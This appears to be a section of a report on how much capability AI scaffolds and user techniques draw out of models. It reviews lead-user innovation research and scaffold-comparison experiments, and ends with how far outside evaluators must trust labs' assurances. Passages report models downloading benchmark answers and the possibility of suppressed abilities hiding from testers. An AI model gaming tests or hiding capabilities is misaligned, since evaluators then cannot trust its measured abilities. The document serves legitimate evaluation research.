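In *The Acquisition and Commercialization of Invention in American Manufacturing*, Arora, Cohen and Walsh (2014) surveyed producers and found that 18% had introduced a new-to-market product between 2007 and 2009. Of these innovating firms, 49% said their most important new product had originated outside the firm. Customers were the most common outside source, named by 26% of innovators. Technology specialists, which in this study means universities, independent inventors and firms that sell research or engineering services, came second with 18%.

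Firms also reported how much of their sales came from the new product. Arora and colleagues compared each outside source with in-house inventions, adjusting for the firm's size, age and industry. The last column of the table roughly combines frequency and value. It starts from an assumed 20% of sales for an in-house invention (the average for all the innovations), adds or subtracts each source's difference, and multiplies the result by the share of firms that named the source.

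| Outside source | Innovators naming it | Share of sales, compared with in-house inventions | Frequency × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 26% | 4.2 points lower | 4.1 |
| Technology specialists | 18% | 6.8 points higher | 4.8 |
| Suppliers | 13% | 2.5 points higher (could be chance) | 2.9 |
| Other firms in the industry | 8% | 0.6 points higher (could be chance) | 1.7 |

Customers supply many more inventions than specialists but slightly less value. The last column is weak evidence, because firms could name several sources and a percentage of sales doesn't account for firm size. But it shows how easily the ranking can change when inventions are measured by value instead of number.

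Arora and colleagues also estimated how many fewer firms would innovate if a source disappeared. By this measure customers matter most, with a loss of 17.6% compared with 10.8% for specialists. The formula is

$$\text{loss}_i = \frac{P_0}{1-P_0}\cdot\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}$$

where *P₀* is the share of firms that don't innovate and *Pᵢ* is the share that innovate using source *i*. It assumes that firms deprived of a source would spread themselves over the remaining options in proportion to how popular those already are. Since 82% of firms don't innovate, most of the deprived firms would simply stop. The result therefore depends on how often firms use a source and says nothing about how good its inventions are.

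A survey of elicitation could show the same difference, with users supplying most of the techniques but a few techniques from labs or universities accounting for most of the elicitation gap. An overseer would probably care more about the few large gains, though small ones can add up. Von Hippel cites a study of rayon manufacturing in which minor technical changes produced about 80% of the reduction in unit costs.

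### Finding the people who are ahead

Arora and colleagues' result concerns the average customer, who is probably not a lead user. A company can use the lead-user method to find the few people, customers or not, whose inventions are worth much more than average.

A small team chooses a trend that matters in its market, such as the move to denser circuit boards, and then looks for people who are already far along it. These people are usually too rare to find by screening a large sample, so the team uses a method von Hippel calls pyramiding. It asks a knowledgeable user to name someone who knows more, asks that person the same question, and repeats the process.

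The chain often leads out of the original field. A car company interested in braking might start with racing drivers, who had learned to pump their brakes by hand to avoid skidding. It might then reach aircraft engineers, who work with heavier vehicles that land at higher speeds and had already automated the technique with antilock brakes. A study of AI use might similarly start with programmers who use agents and end with someone who automates a laboratory, where a mistake ruins a week's samples.

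The team then collects the solutions these lead users have built, whereas ordinary market research would record only that a customer wanted something more convenient and leave the solution to the company's engineers. The team combines several of these solutions into a product concept, which other users can rate against the alternatives. In the circuit-board study, 173 users compared a concept based on lead users' features with three others, including the best system on sale. More than 80% preferred the concept based on lead users' features.

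The best-known test of the whole method took place at 3M. By May 2000, five of the company's divisions had completed seven lead-user projects and funded further development of the ideas from five of those projects. Von Hippel and four co-authors compared these ideas with 42 others that the same divisions had funded over the same period after conventional market research.

| | Lead-user ideas (5) | Conventional ideas (42) |
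|---|---|---|
| Forecast annual sales in year 5 | $146 million | $18 million |
| Forecast market share in year 5 | 68% | 33% |
| Novelty compared with competitors (out of 10) | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Became the basis of a major new product line | 5 | 1 |

Luck is a poor explanation for the last row. If the six ideas that led to major product lines had been a random draw from the 47, the probability that all five lead-user ideas would have been among them is about one in 250,000. But the comparison has other problems. The sales figures are forecasts, which the researchers cut by 25% because 3M's forecasts had tended to be too optimistic. Projects weren't randomly assigned to methods. The researchers looked for differences in the teams' ability, motivation and opportunities and found none that mattered, but they couldn't rule them out. They also left out the two unfunded lead-user projects and any conventional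 ideas that 3M had turned down. The co-authors included von Hippel, who developed the theory, and Mary Sonnack, the 3M scientist who had helped turn pyramiding into an industrial process.

An eightfold difference is large enough that some advantage probably remains despite all this. But the difference is weaker evidence that lead users would tell an AI lab anything new. In the library study, managers at two companies that sold catalogue systems rated 25 of 39 user modifications as at least medium in commercial importance, but said that only 10–20% contained information new to their firms. The managers had generally known about the need but hadn't built anything to meet it.

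### What people who build with AI report

Several recent studies have asked people how they work with language models. Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts*, came closest to asking where respondents got their methods. In May 2025 they surveyed 74 software professionals in six countries, recruited through professional networks, LinkedIn and direct contacts. When asked what guidelines they followed in writing prompts, 34 respondents said none, 26 relied on their own practices, 20 used online resources and only 3 had company-wide standards. The survey also found that 46% never reused a prompt.

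Much prompting know-how thus seems to stay with individuals, and even they don't always retain it. But "personal practices" could include both techniques people invented and ones they read about and forgot the source of. The sample was also small and not random, and 31% of respondents were researchers.

People who develop prompts by watching one model can draw opposite conclusions. For *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers from universities, large companies, startups and open-source projects. All had learned how their model behaved by running prompts and looking at the results. Nine put worked examples in their prompts to improve the output, while three believed that examples made the model copy them too closely. Each developer may have been right about their own task. A survey that collects such beliefs without testing them would count both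 as techniques.

Interviews with agent builders support the idea that producers' own staff are an important group of users. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering. Eighteen also used such agents in their daily work, and one described a loop of "using the agent while also finding ways to optimize it". Fifteen worked for large technology companies and only one for a startup, so the interviews provide less evidence about agent companies.

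The interviews and a follow-up survey of 80 builders covered how people develop agents, so they don't establish who first thought of a technique. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) provides some evidence of AI systems' role. In its survey of 53 deployed agents, people had written the main instructions by hand for 34% and with help from a language model for 45%. Only 9% used a prompt optimiser, a program that searches automatically for better wording. Those figures are a year old, and the automated share has probably grown.

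*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), by Lee, Howison and colleagues, is the closest thing to a lead-user study of hobbyists. They drew on von Hippel's work on user innovation to study r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. They closely read 134 posts, selected from 52,518 made between March 2023 and January 2025.

In one study of a user forum, some personal projects became shared tools. The makers of a voice assistant and a phone app published their code after other members showed strong interest. Someone tired of unstable software for running models made a more stable version, KoboldCpp. A discussion about how to test systems that look up documents led a member to build a toolkit for testing them. Much of the forum's work went into getting models to run at all on home hardware, which is not elicitation. Because the study selected the most-discussed posts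 within each topic, it can't show how many members invent something or what happens to inventions that nobody comments on.

*Prompting AI Art* (2023) suggests that enthusiasts know things that ordinary users don't. People recruited from a crowdsourcing site wrote rich descriptions for an image generator, but they didn't use the special vocabulary that AI art communities had developed to get better pictures. This gap may be narrowing now that agents can write code for people who can't. *Growing One's AI Tools* (2026) observes that past cases of user-built tools clustered among people with unusual technical resources or access to professional help. An AI agent can supply some of that help, so the rates in von Hippel's table may be too low for AI.

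### A lead-user study of elicitation

Nobody seems to have published a study that finds lead users of AI models, then collects and tests their elicitation techniques. The AI Dungeon players of 2020 look like lead users in hindsight, but a study would have to find such people before other users catch up.

The study would need two samples. Researchers would use a random sample of a few hundred people who use models at work or at home to estimate how common invention is. They would build a second sample by pyramiding to look for the best techniques. They could start the referral chains from people at labs, agent companies, universities and hobbyist forums, so that no group is reached only through another's contacts. Luo, Liu and Cui (2025), in *Identifying Lead Users on Social Media to Foster Digital Innovation*, used a language model to score Reddit users for lead-user traits. This would be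 a cheap way to find starting points, but only among people who post.

The screening questions should cover the two traits that define a lead user, for which *Measuring Lead Userness* (2025) offers a tested scale, and then the origin of the technique:

1. What do you get a model to do that most people in your position don't yet?
2. What would it be worth to you if the model did this reliably?
3. In the past year, have you changed a prompt, a tool or the software around a model to make this work better? Please attach it.
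4. Where did you first see the idea: in a lab's documentation, a product, a paper, a forum, a colleague's work, a suggestion from a model, or nowhere?
5. Who employed you at the time, and who else has seen it?

The one-year limit is there because von Hippel's respondents couldn't remember how minor improvements had come about. A dated chat log would be better evidence than memory.

Researchers would then test every technique on the same open-weight model, run on their own machines. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees reported that a provider's model updates could change an agent's performance even when its builders had changed nothing. An assistant would remove names and put the techniques into a common format, so that the testers wouldn't know whether a technique came from a professor or a teenager. Each technique would have the same token limit.

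Studies can feasibly collect prompts from thousands of people. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports experiments in which 3,750 people submitted nearly 37,000 prompts. On a task with a clear goal and fixed criteria, changes in how people wrote their prompts accounted for about half the gain from a model upgrade. How much these changes mattered depended heavily on the type of task, so an elicitation study should use several types, including some that lead users propose.

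Suppose the researchers run each technique and a competent default scaffold on the same *n* tasks, and the two have different outcomes on a share *d* of them. If the technique makes no real difference, the standard error of the measured gain is

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 400 tasks and *d* = 0.2, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. A technique might have to gain at least 5 points to pass. Among 200 worthless techniques, two or three would pass by luck, so any technique that passes should be tested again on 400 unused tasks.

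The table gives the result that would count in favour of each source.

| Source | Result that would count |
|---|---|
| Labs | Most techniques that pass trace back to a lab's documentation or product, whoever submitted them |
| Agent companies | Their staff's techniques gain the most, or other people's trace back to their products |
| Academics | Techniques that pass appeared in papers before they appeared in products or on forums |
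| Independent developers | They have dated evidence of using a technique before any lab, company or paper described it |
| AI systems | Techniques that a model writes from the task description alone pass as often as people's, on the same budget |

Arora and colleagues' survey shows why the study should report both how many techniques from each source pass and how large their gains are.

A null result would be harder to interpret. If none of 300 randomly chosen users had a technique that passed, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of users have one. But 1% of ten million users is 100,000 people. The pyramiding sample is meant to find them, but it can also fail because the people with the most valuable techniques have the most reason to refuse to take part. Researchers could let a company run the test tasks on its own computers with the same open model and report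 only the score. They would then learn how large the improvement was but not what produced it, and they would have to trust the company not to tune its technique to the tasks.

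## Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the scaffold

Leaderboard entrants choose both a model and a scaffold, so a high score could come from either. Running one model with several scaffolds on the same tasks isolates the scaffold's effect. Researchers have done this often enough to find a rough pattern: with competent scaffolds and plenty of time, changing the scaffold usually moves a strong model's score by only a few percentage points, and the labs' own scaffolds don't consistently outperform outsiders'. Some experiments have found gaps of 30 points or more, but most of these are explained by a poor scaffold, a weak model or a short time limit.

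### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe, which calls the model several times before each step. One call generates a suggested strategy, several generate possible actions, and several more rate them. The software then carries out only the top-rated action.

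In February 2026 METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex would do much better than other scaffolds, as sceptics of these measurements suspected given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into these two scaffolds. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%.

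A bootstrap sample imitates repeating the experiment with different tasks. From a list of 100 tasks, a computer draws 100 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appear several times and about 37 don't appear at all. It recalculates both scaffolds' scores on the drawn tasks, records which is higher, and repeats the process many times. If one scaffold wins in at least 97.5% of the samples, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few lucky tasks. Claude Code won in 50.7% of the samples, which favours neither scaffold. Codex won in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but doesn't establish that Triframe is better.

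A tie doesn't prove that two scaffolds are equally good, because noise can hide a moderate difference. The labs' tools were also compared with the scaffold that seemed stronger for each model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and the reverse was true for GPT-5.

METR also looked for technical explanations. It read transcripts of tasks on which the labs' tools did much worse, and rescored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of spaces or line breaks. Giving Claude Code four times the original budget of 8 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result. OpenAI's specialised GPT-5-Codex model might have suited Codex better than GPT-5 did. METR doubts that it would have more than doubled the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be sizeable.

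The most important limit is probably that people mainly use these tools interactively, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, recognised that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway, where a user might have told it to try again. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well these tools serve a programmer who checks in every few minutes.

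### Six pairs on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench's organisers ran several more models on version 2.1, the repaired set of 89 tasks, each in both its lab's own tool and Terminus 2, their baseline scaffold. The scores come from a mid-2026 copy of the leaderboard. The last column gives the lab tool's lead, with the margin of error calculated as for the version 2.0 leaderboard pairs.

| Model | Lab's own tool | Terminus 2 | Lab tool's lead |
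|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI, 83.4% | 78.2% | 5.2 ± 3.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code, 83.1% | 80.4% | 2.7 ± 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 ± 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code, 69.7% | 66.1% | 3.6 ± 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI, 70.7% | 70.3% | 0.4 ± 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI, 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 ± 3.7 |

The labs' tools beat the baseline, Terminus 2, with five of the six models, but only two of those leads are larger than the margin of error. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google's tool was clearly worse than the baseline. The average lead is 1.4 points. Since Terminus 2 is a baseline, the table can't show whether the labs' tools are better than the best agent companies' products.

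Repairing the benchmark reversed the result of one of these comparisons. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code scored lower than Terminus 2 on version 2.0 but higher on the repaired version 2.1 (70.1% to 63.8%), according to Terminal-Bench figures archived by Snorkel AI.

Vals AI, a company that runs its own evaluations, also ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 and got the opposite order. GPT-5.5 solved 76.4% of the tasks in Terminus 2 but only 57.3% in Codex, and Opus 4.8 did slightly better in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code (71.9% against 69.7%). The two evaluators roughly agree about Terminus 2, but their scores for GPT-5.5 in Codex are 26 points apart. Vals AI does not explain the gap. Its Codex runs took less than half as long as its Terminus 2 runs, so perhaps Codex used a lower reasoning setting or stopped too early. The difference in how the evaluators set up this one agent changed its score more than any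 change of scaffold in the table did.

### Slow scaffolds and time limits

Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. To see how much speed mattered, they ran OpenAI's models in Codex and Terminus 2 with the normal time limits and again with limits 32 times as long.

At the normal time limits, Codex led Terminus 2 by about 20 points with GPT-5.4, and extra time closed most or all of that gap. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, extra time cut Codex's lead from about 30 points to 5. In an earlier abstract, Buchanan and colleagues put the largest gap at 29.9 points and attributed it to time rather than capability.

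Whether that counts as an elicitation gap depends on the task. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can leave the model running overnight, so the two scaffolds are nearly equivalent for that purpose. But speed would matter a great deal during an attack on a network whose defenders are responding.

A newer model can also shrink the gap between scaffolds. At the normal limits, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the Terminus 2 score by 23 points, from 54.8% to 78.2%, but the Codex score by only 6, from 77.3% to 83.4%. A tester who used only Terminus 2 would therefore have reported a much larger improvement than one who used only Codex.

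The organisers have since set a flat limit of eight hours per task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and frontier models now rarely reach it.

### Large gaps and weak baselines

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had found the improvement and reported it to the team.

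Carlini also found grading errors. The team had allowed for small variations in numerical results, but where its own three runs had given identical numbers, the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some vague questions had more than one valid answer. After the team corrected the grades of eight tasks and dropped one impossible task, the score rose to 95%. The scaffold accounts for 36 points of the rise from 42% to 95%, and the corrections account for the other 17.

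Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but lowered Opus 4.1's by almost 10 points. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

METR's result with the same model somewhat supports the second. If Opus 4.5 needed Claude Code to perform well, it should have done worse in METR's ReAct loop, and it didn't. The tasks were different, so this isn't conclusive, but CORE-Agent looks like an unusually bad match for Opus 4.5.

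Other large gaps also involve a scaffold that was badly suited to the test. Zhang and colleagues cite a set of bug-fixing tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34% when it moved from SWE-agent to a general-purpose scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) mentions a larger gap on another benchmark, where one scaffold scored 19.1% with minimal code connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full adapter. The model and the scaffold were the same, so the 54-point difference came from the connecting code.

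*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* shows that such problems are hard to avoid even in a careful experiment. Its author, Jason Starace, published his hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. He then tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web and read files. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, one wrote a plan before acting, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

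On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software bug, and counting them as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but the ReAct loop had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Part of the gap may therefore come from the search tool rather than the planning.

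### Comparing a change of scaffold with a rerun

A difference in score between two scaffolds means little unless we know how much a single scaffold's score varies between identical runs. To compare the two, Liu and Han ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. They kept the agents offline because, in early trials with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts.

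A rerun typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Most of these changes cancel out, since some tasks go from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. On the 445 other tasks that Liu and Han could score, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. mini-SWE-agent has only a command line, while Claude Code also has special tools for files and searching, long instructions, and automatic shortening of the conversation.

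The study's results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In the first run, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

A few differences did hold up. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length and OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A developer who chose a scaffold based on results from a different model could easily choose the wrong one.

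*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) tested four small open-weight models in five scaffolds on 413 software problems. With a Qwen model, SWE-agent and DeepSeek's scaffold solved almost the same number, but each solved dozens that the other missed. Variation between reruns could explain these differences, even if the two scaffolds have the same strengths. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, running one scaffold twice would give different results on about 54 of the 413 problems. Liu and Han looked for tasks on which one scaffold reliably did better and found no sign of any.

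*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, also found small differences in success between scaffolds. They tested two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 terminal tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt. With the same model, the scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. With 50 tasks and one run each, the experiment could have missed real differences of several points.

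The scaffolds differed far more in token use and cost. Vats and Golev found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens used per solved task. In Liu and Han's runs, the most expensive scaffold cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model and the tasks. A scaffold sends its instructions and tool descriptions to the model at every step, and these come to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Even so, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used more tokens overall.

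Where someone can check the answers, a cheaper scaffold can produce better results, because one that costs a third as much allows three attempts for the same price. Studies that compare scaffolds on one attempt per task do not measure this advantage.

### Weaker models need more help

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scaffolds across ten models on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit for each part an agent completed. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, a small, locally run model. The higher a model's average score, the less its score tended to vary across scaffolds (correlation −0.76).

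Small models often fail at the mechanics of using a tool. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 on terminal tasks in a scaffold designed for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands, which expects more complex tool calls. When a model can't format a command correctly, the test can't measure whether it knows what the command should do.

Limiting the context window, the amount of text that a model can read at once, has a similar effect. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed one scaffold so that it shortened old tool results as the window filled up and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the agent completely solved 72 of 169 software problems, up from 43 before the changes. With a wide window, the results on those problems were close with and without the changes. Yao and colleagues let conversations reach 200,000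 tokens before the scaffolds had to shorten them, so Lewis's large gain is better evidence about short windows than about how people usually run frontier models.

The GAIA experiment is the main evidence against Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds. However, GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by only about 6 points on the same questions, and the difference in tools affects every comparison with the ReAct loop. Stronger models probably cope better with clumsy tool formats, but they can't make up for the lack of a search engine.

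### Labs' scaffolds with their own models

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team concluded from CORE-Bench that labs will gain a lasting advantage over other scaffold builders if they fine-tune their models to work well with their own scaffolds. Agent companies usually can't do this with rented models. There is evidence that fine-tuning can fit a model to a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another.

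So far, though, labs' own scaffolds have shown no clear advantage with their own models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in Princeton's mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set of tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek's own scaffold did no better with a DeepSeek model than the three outside scaffolds.

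The Harness-Bench scores are less favourable to OpenAI. The table shows how Codex did with three OpenAI models.

| Model | Codex | Best of the other six scaffolds | Codex's rank out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.8 | OpenClaw, 73.1 | 6th |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 66.8 | Goose, 69.6 | 6th |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.3 | Claude Code, 69.5 | 5th |

The best scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol began as one independent developer's project, and the best for Luna comes from OpenAI's main competitor. These gaps are only 2 to 3 points, and each combination ran once, so the exact order is not very reliable. On a separate set of 26 tasks involving images and other media, Codex came first with two of the three models. OpenAI designed Codex for programming, and most of these tasks were not programming. Even so, if OpenAI's models worked much better with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex should have ranked higher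 than sixth.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, reports that its Copilot CLI matched or outperformed the model vendors' scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This is consistent with the preceding evidence, although GitHub was testing its own product and has an interest in the result.

These comparisons agree better with each other than with the April leaderboard, where ForgeCode beat Claude Code by almost 22 points with the same model. Faulty tasks, time limits and downloaded answers contributed to that gap, along with whatever ForgeCode's designers did well. *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% score from its public code. Outsiders can match the labs' scaffolds and sometimes beat them by a few points, but the controlled experiments give no reason to expect 20-point leads with a frontier model and a fair test.

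### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues' "Binding Constraint Thesis" holds that, on long tasks and among frontier models of similar ability, scores often vary at least as much with the scaffold as with the model. Their theoretical argument is that a model has access only to what the scaffold puts in its context, retains nothing else between calls, and receives feedback on its mistakes only if the scaffold provides it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold still controls what happens after one.

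On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another in a standard scaffold. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

*How good is your harness?* reaches a similar conclusion with a statistical model of Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. It estimates that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price-performance than models did. For one model on one benchmark, efficiency differed by up to 100-fold between scaffolds. This finding is easier to reconcile with Liu and Han's results because price-performance includes cost.

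The Terminal-Bench 2.0 estimate is less reliable because entrants chose which model to use with which scaffold, and some of the top scaffolds had access to answers. Such access can especially distort an estimate of how much the best scaffold adds, because a single inflated score can set the maximum. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that analyses the same leaderboard, concludes that the scores don't support a "harness-only interpretation", since agents still need a model that can plan, write code and debug.

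An experiment that runs every model in every scaffold avoids the problem of self-selected pairs. Zhang and colleagues divide the variance of the scores into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[B(M,H)] = V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{scaffold}} + V_{\text{pairing}}$$

The first two parts measure how much average scores differ between models and between scaffolds. The third covers combinations of model and scaffold that score higher or lower than those averages would predict. Harness-Bench has the grid of scores needed to calculate all three. The table gives the shares for eight of its models, leaving out the two small ones, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, so that the models compared are closer in ability.

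| Scaffolds included | Model | Scaffold | Pairing and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| All except Nanobot | 44% | 5% | 51% |

With all seven scaffolds, the model and the scaffold matter about equally. But most of the scaffold's share comes from Nanobot, which averaged 64.4 while the other six averaged between 67.3 and 68.7. Without Nanobot, the scaffold's share falls from 28% to 5%. How much the scaffold matters therefore depends on which scaffolds are compared.

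Zhang and colleagues say an experiment could refute their thesis by showing that scores vary more with the model than with the scaffold. Harness-Bench shows this, narrowly when Nanobot is included and clearly when it is excluded. They also give a second version of the thesis, which counts the pairing share as part of the scaffold's effect, and neither row of the table refutes that version. But each combination ran only once, so the pairing share also includes random noise. Harness-Bench tasks averaged 16 model calls, so they may be too short to test a thesis about long tasks.

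Matching scaffolds to models also gained little. Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. Average scores changed by at most 0.14 points compared with using one scaffold for every model. The share of tasks completed perfectly rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points, so the choice may matter more to someone who needs finished work.

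Some people think models have come to need less control from their scaffolds. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, dates the change to OpenAI's first reasoning model in late 2024. It argues that a tightly controlled scaffold could hold a model back from then on, and that Claude Code succeeded because it gave the model a command line and let it decide what to do at each step.

A 2024 METR study of GPT-4 suggested that the lab's training matters more than outside scaffolding. OpenAI's post-training raised success on agent tasks by 26 points, while METR's own work on prompts, tools and selecting among actions added only 8, a gain that could have been chance. AutoGPT and the LangChain version of ReAct both did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent. Those models and scaffolds are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

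More recent evidence also favours this view. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5 solved about as many hard tasks after they removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, or switched to a release from a year earlier. Each change made a difference of at most one task in 45. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found no clear improvement across 35 releases of Qwen Code. Zhang and colleagues reply that Anthropic has kept redesigning Claude Code's components instead of discarding them. But the redesigns could serve other purposes, such as lower cost or a better user experience, without raising the pass rate.

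The newest models also do very well in plain scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the organisers' test with Codex, and 87.3% in Vals AI's test with Terminus 2. However, scores this high leave little room for a better scaffold to help.

Harder tests are more informative, but few of them compare scaffolds. Liu and Han cite one that does, Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional tasks. Scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. However, most combinations were run only once, and testing twelve models but only five scaffolds tends to make the range for models wider. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, where the best models initially solved about 34% of the tasks, the organisers published results for each model in only one scaffold, usually the lab's own. A scaffold that added 10 points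 there would matter more than one that added 2 points to a score of 87%, but those results don't show whether such a scaffold exists.

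## Improvements made inside labs and by AI systems

Outsiders could obtain every scaffold in those experiments. A lab may also have unreleased internal tools, which don't appear on leaderboards or in public commit histories. These records also seldom show whether an AI system designed a scaffold, because a person usually publishes the result.

### What labs disclose about elicitation

Labs describe some of their elicitation work in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. In its cards from early 2025, for example, OpenAI listed special training, scaffolding and prompting among the methods it used to test for dangerous capabilities. The training produced a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, so that a refusal couldn't hide an ability. OpenAI also warned that other scaffolds might draw out more capability. Readers can learn from such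 a list which kinds of method the testers tried, but not how long they spent on each or whether another team at the lab had a better method.

An outside evaluator can learn more, but not everything. When METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then looked for reasons the estimate might be far too low.

| Possible reason for a low result | How METR dealt with it |
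|---|---|
| Too little computation | Allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million |
| Broken tasks | Removed seven, which raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes |
| A better public scaffold | Tried Codex, which did worse, with a time horizon of under an hour on a slightly different set of tasks |
| Better internal tools or techniques | Relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any known to improve performance "drastically" |
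| Suppressed abilities | Relied on OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't artificially suppressed any relevant ones |
| Conflicting internal results | Relied on OpenAI's assurance that it knew of none that directly contradicted METR's main findings |

METR could investigate the first three itself, but it assumed the other three were true without independently verifying them. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published review.

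The word "drastically" leaves room for a sizeable gap. Suppose OpenAI had five unshared techniques that each lengthened the time horizon by 25%, none drastic on its own. If their effects multiplied, they would roughly triple the model's time horizon (1.25⁵ ≈ 3) to a little over 8 hours, still well below the 20 hours that METR considered too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying. METR's forecast had less room for error. Its worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and tripling that gives about 40 hours. There is no evidence that OpenAI had such techniques, but its assurance would not have ruled them out.

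METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a more recent example, although it concerned the risk of harm from misaligned models, not elicitation. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withheld details about internal scaffolds could also change an evaluator's opinion.

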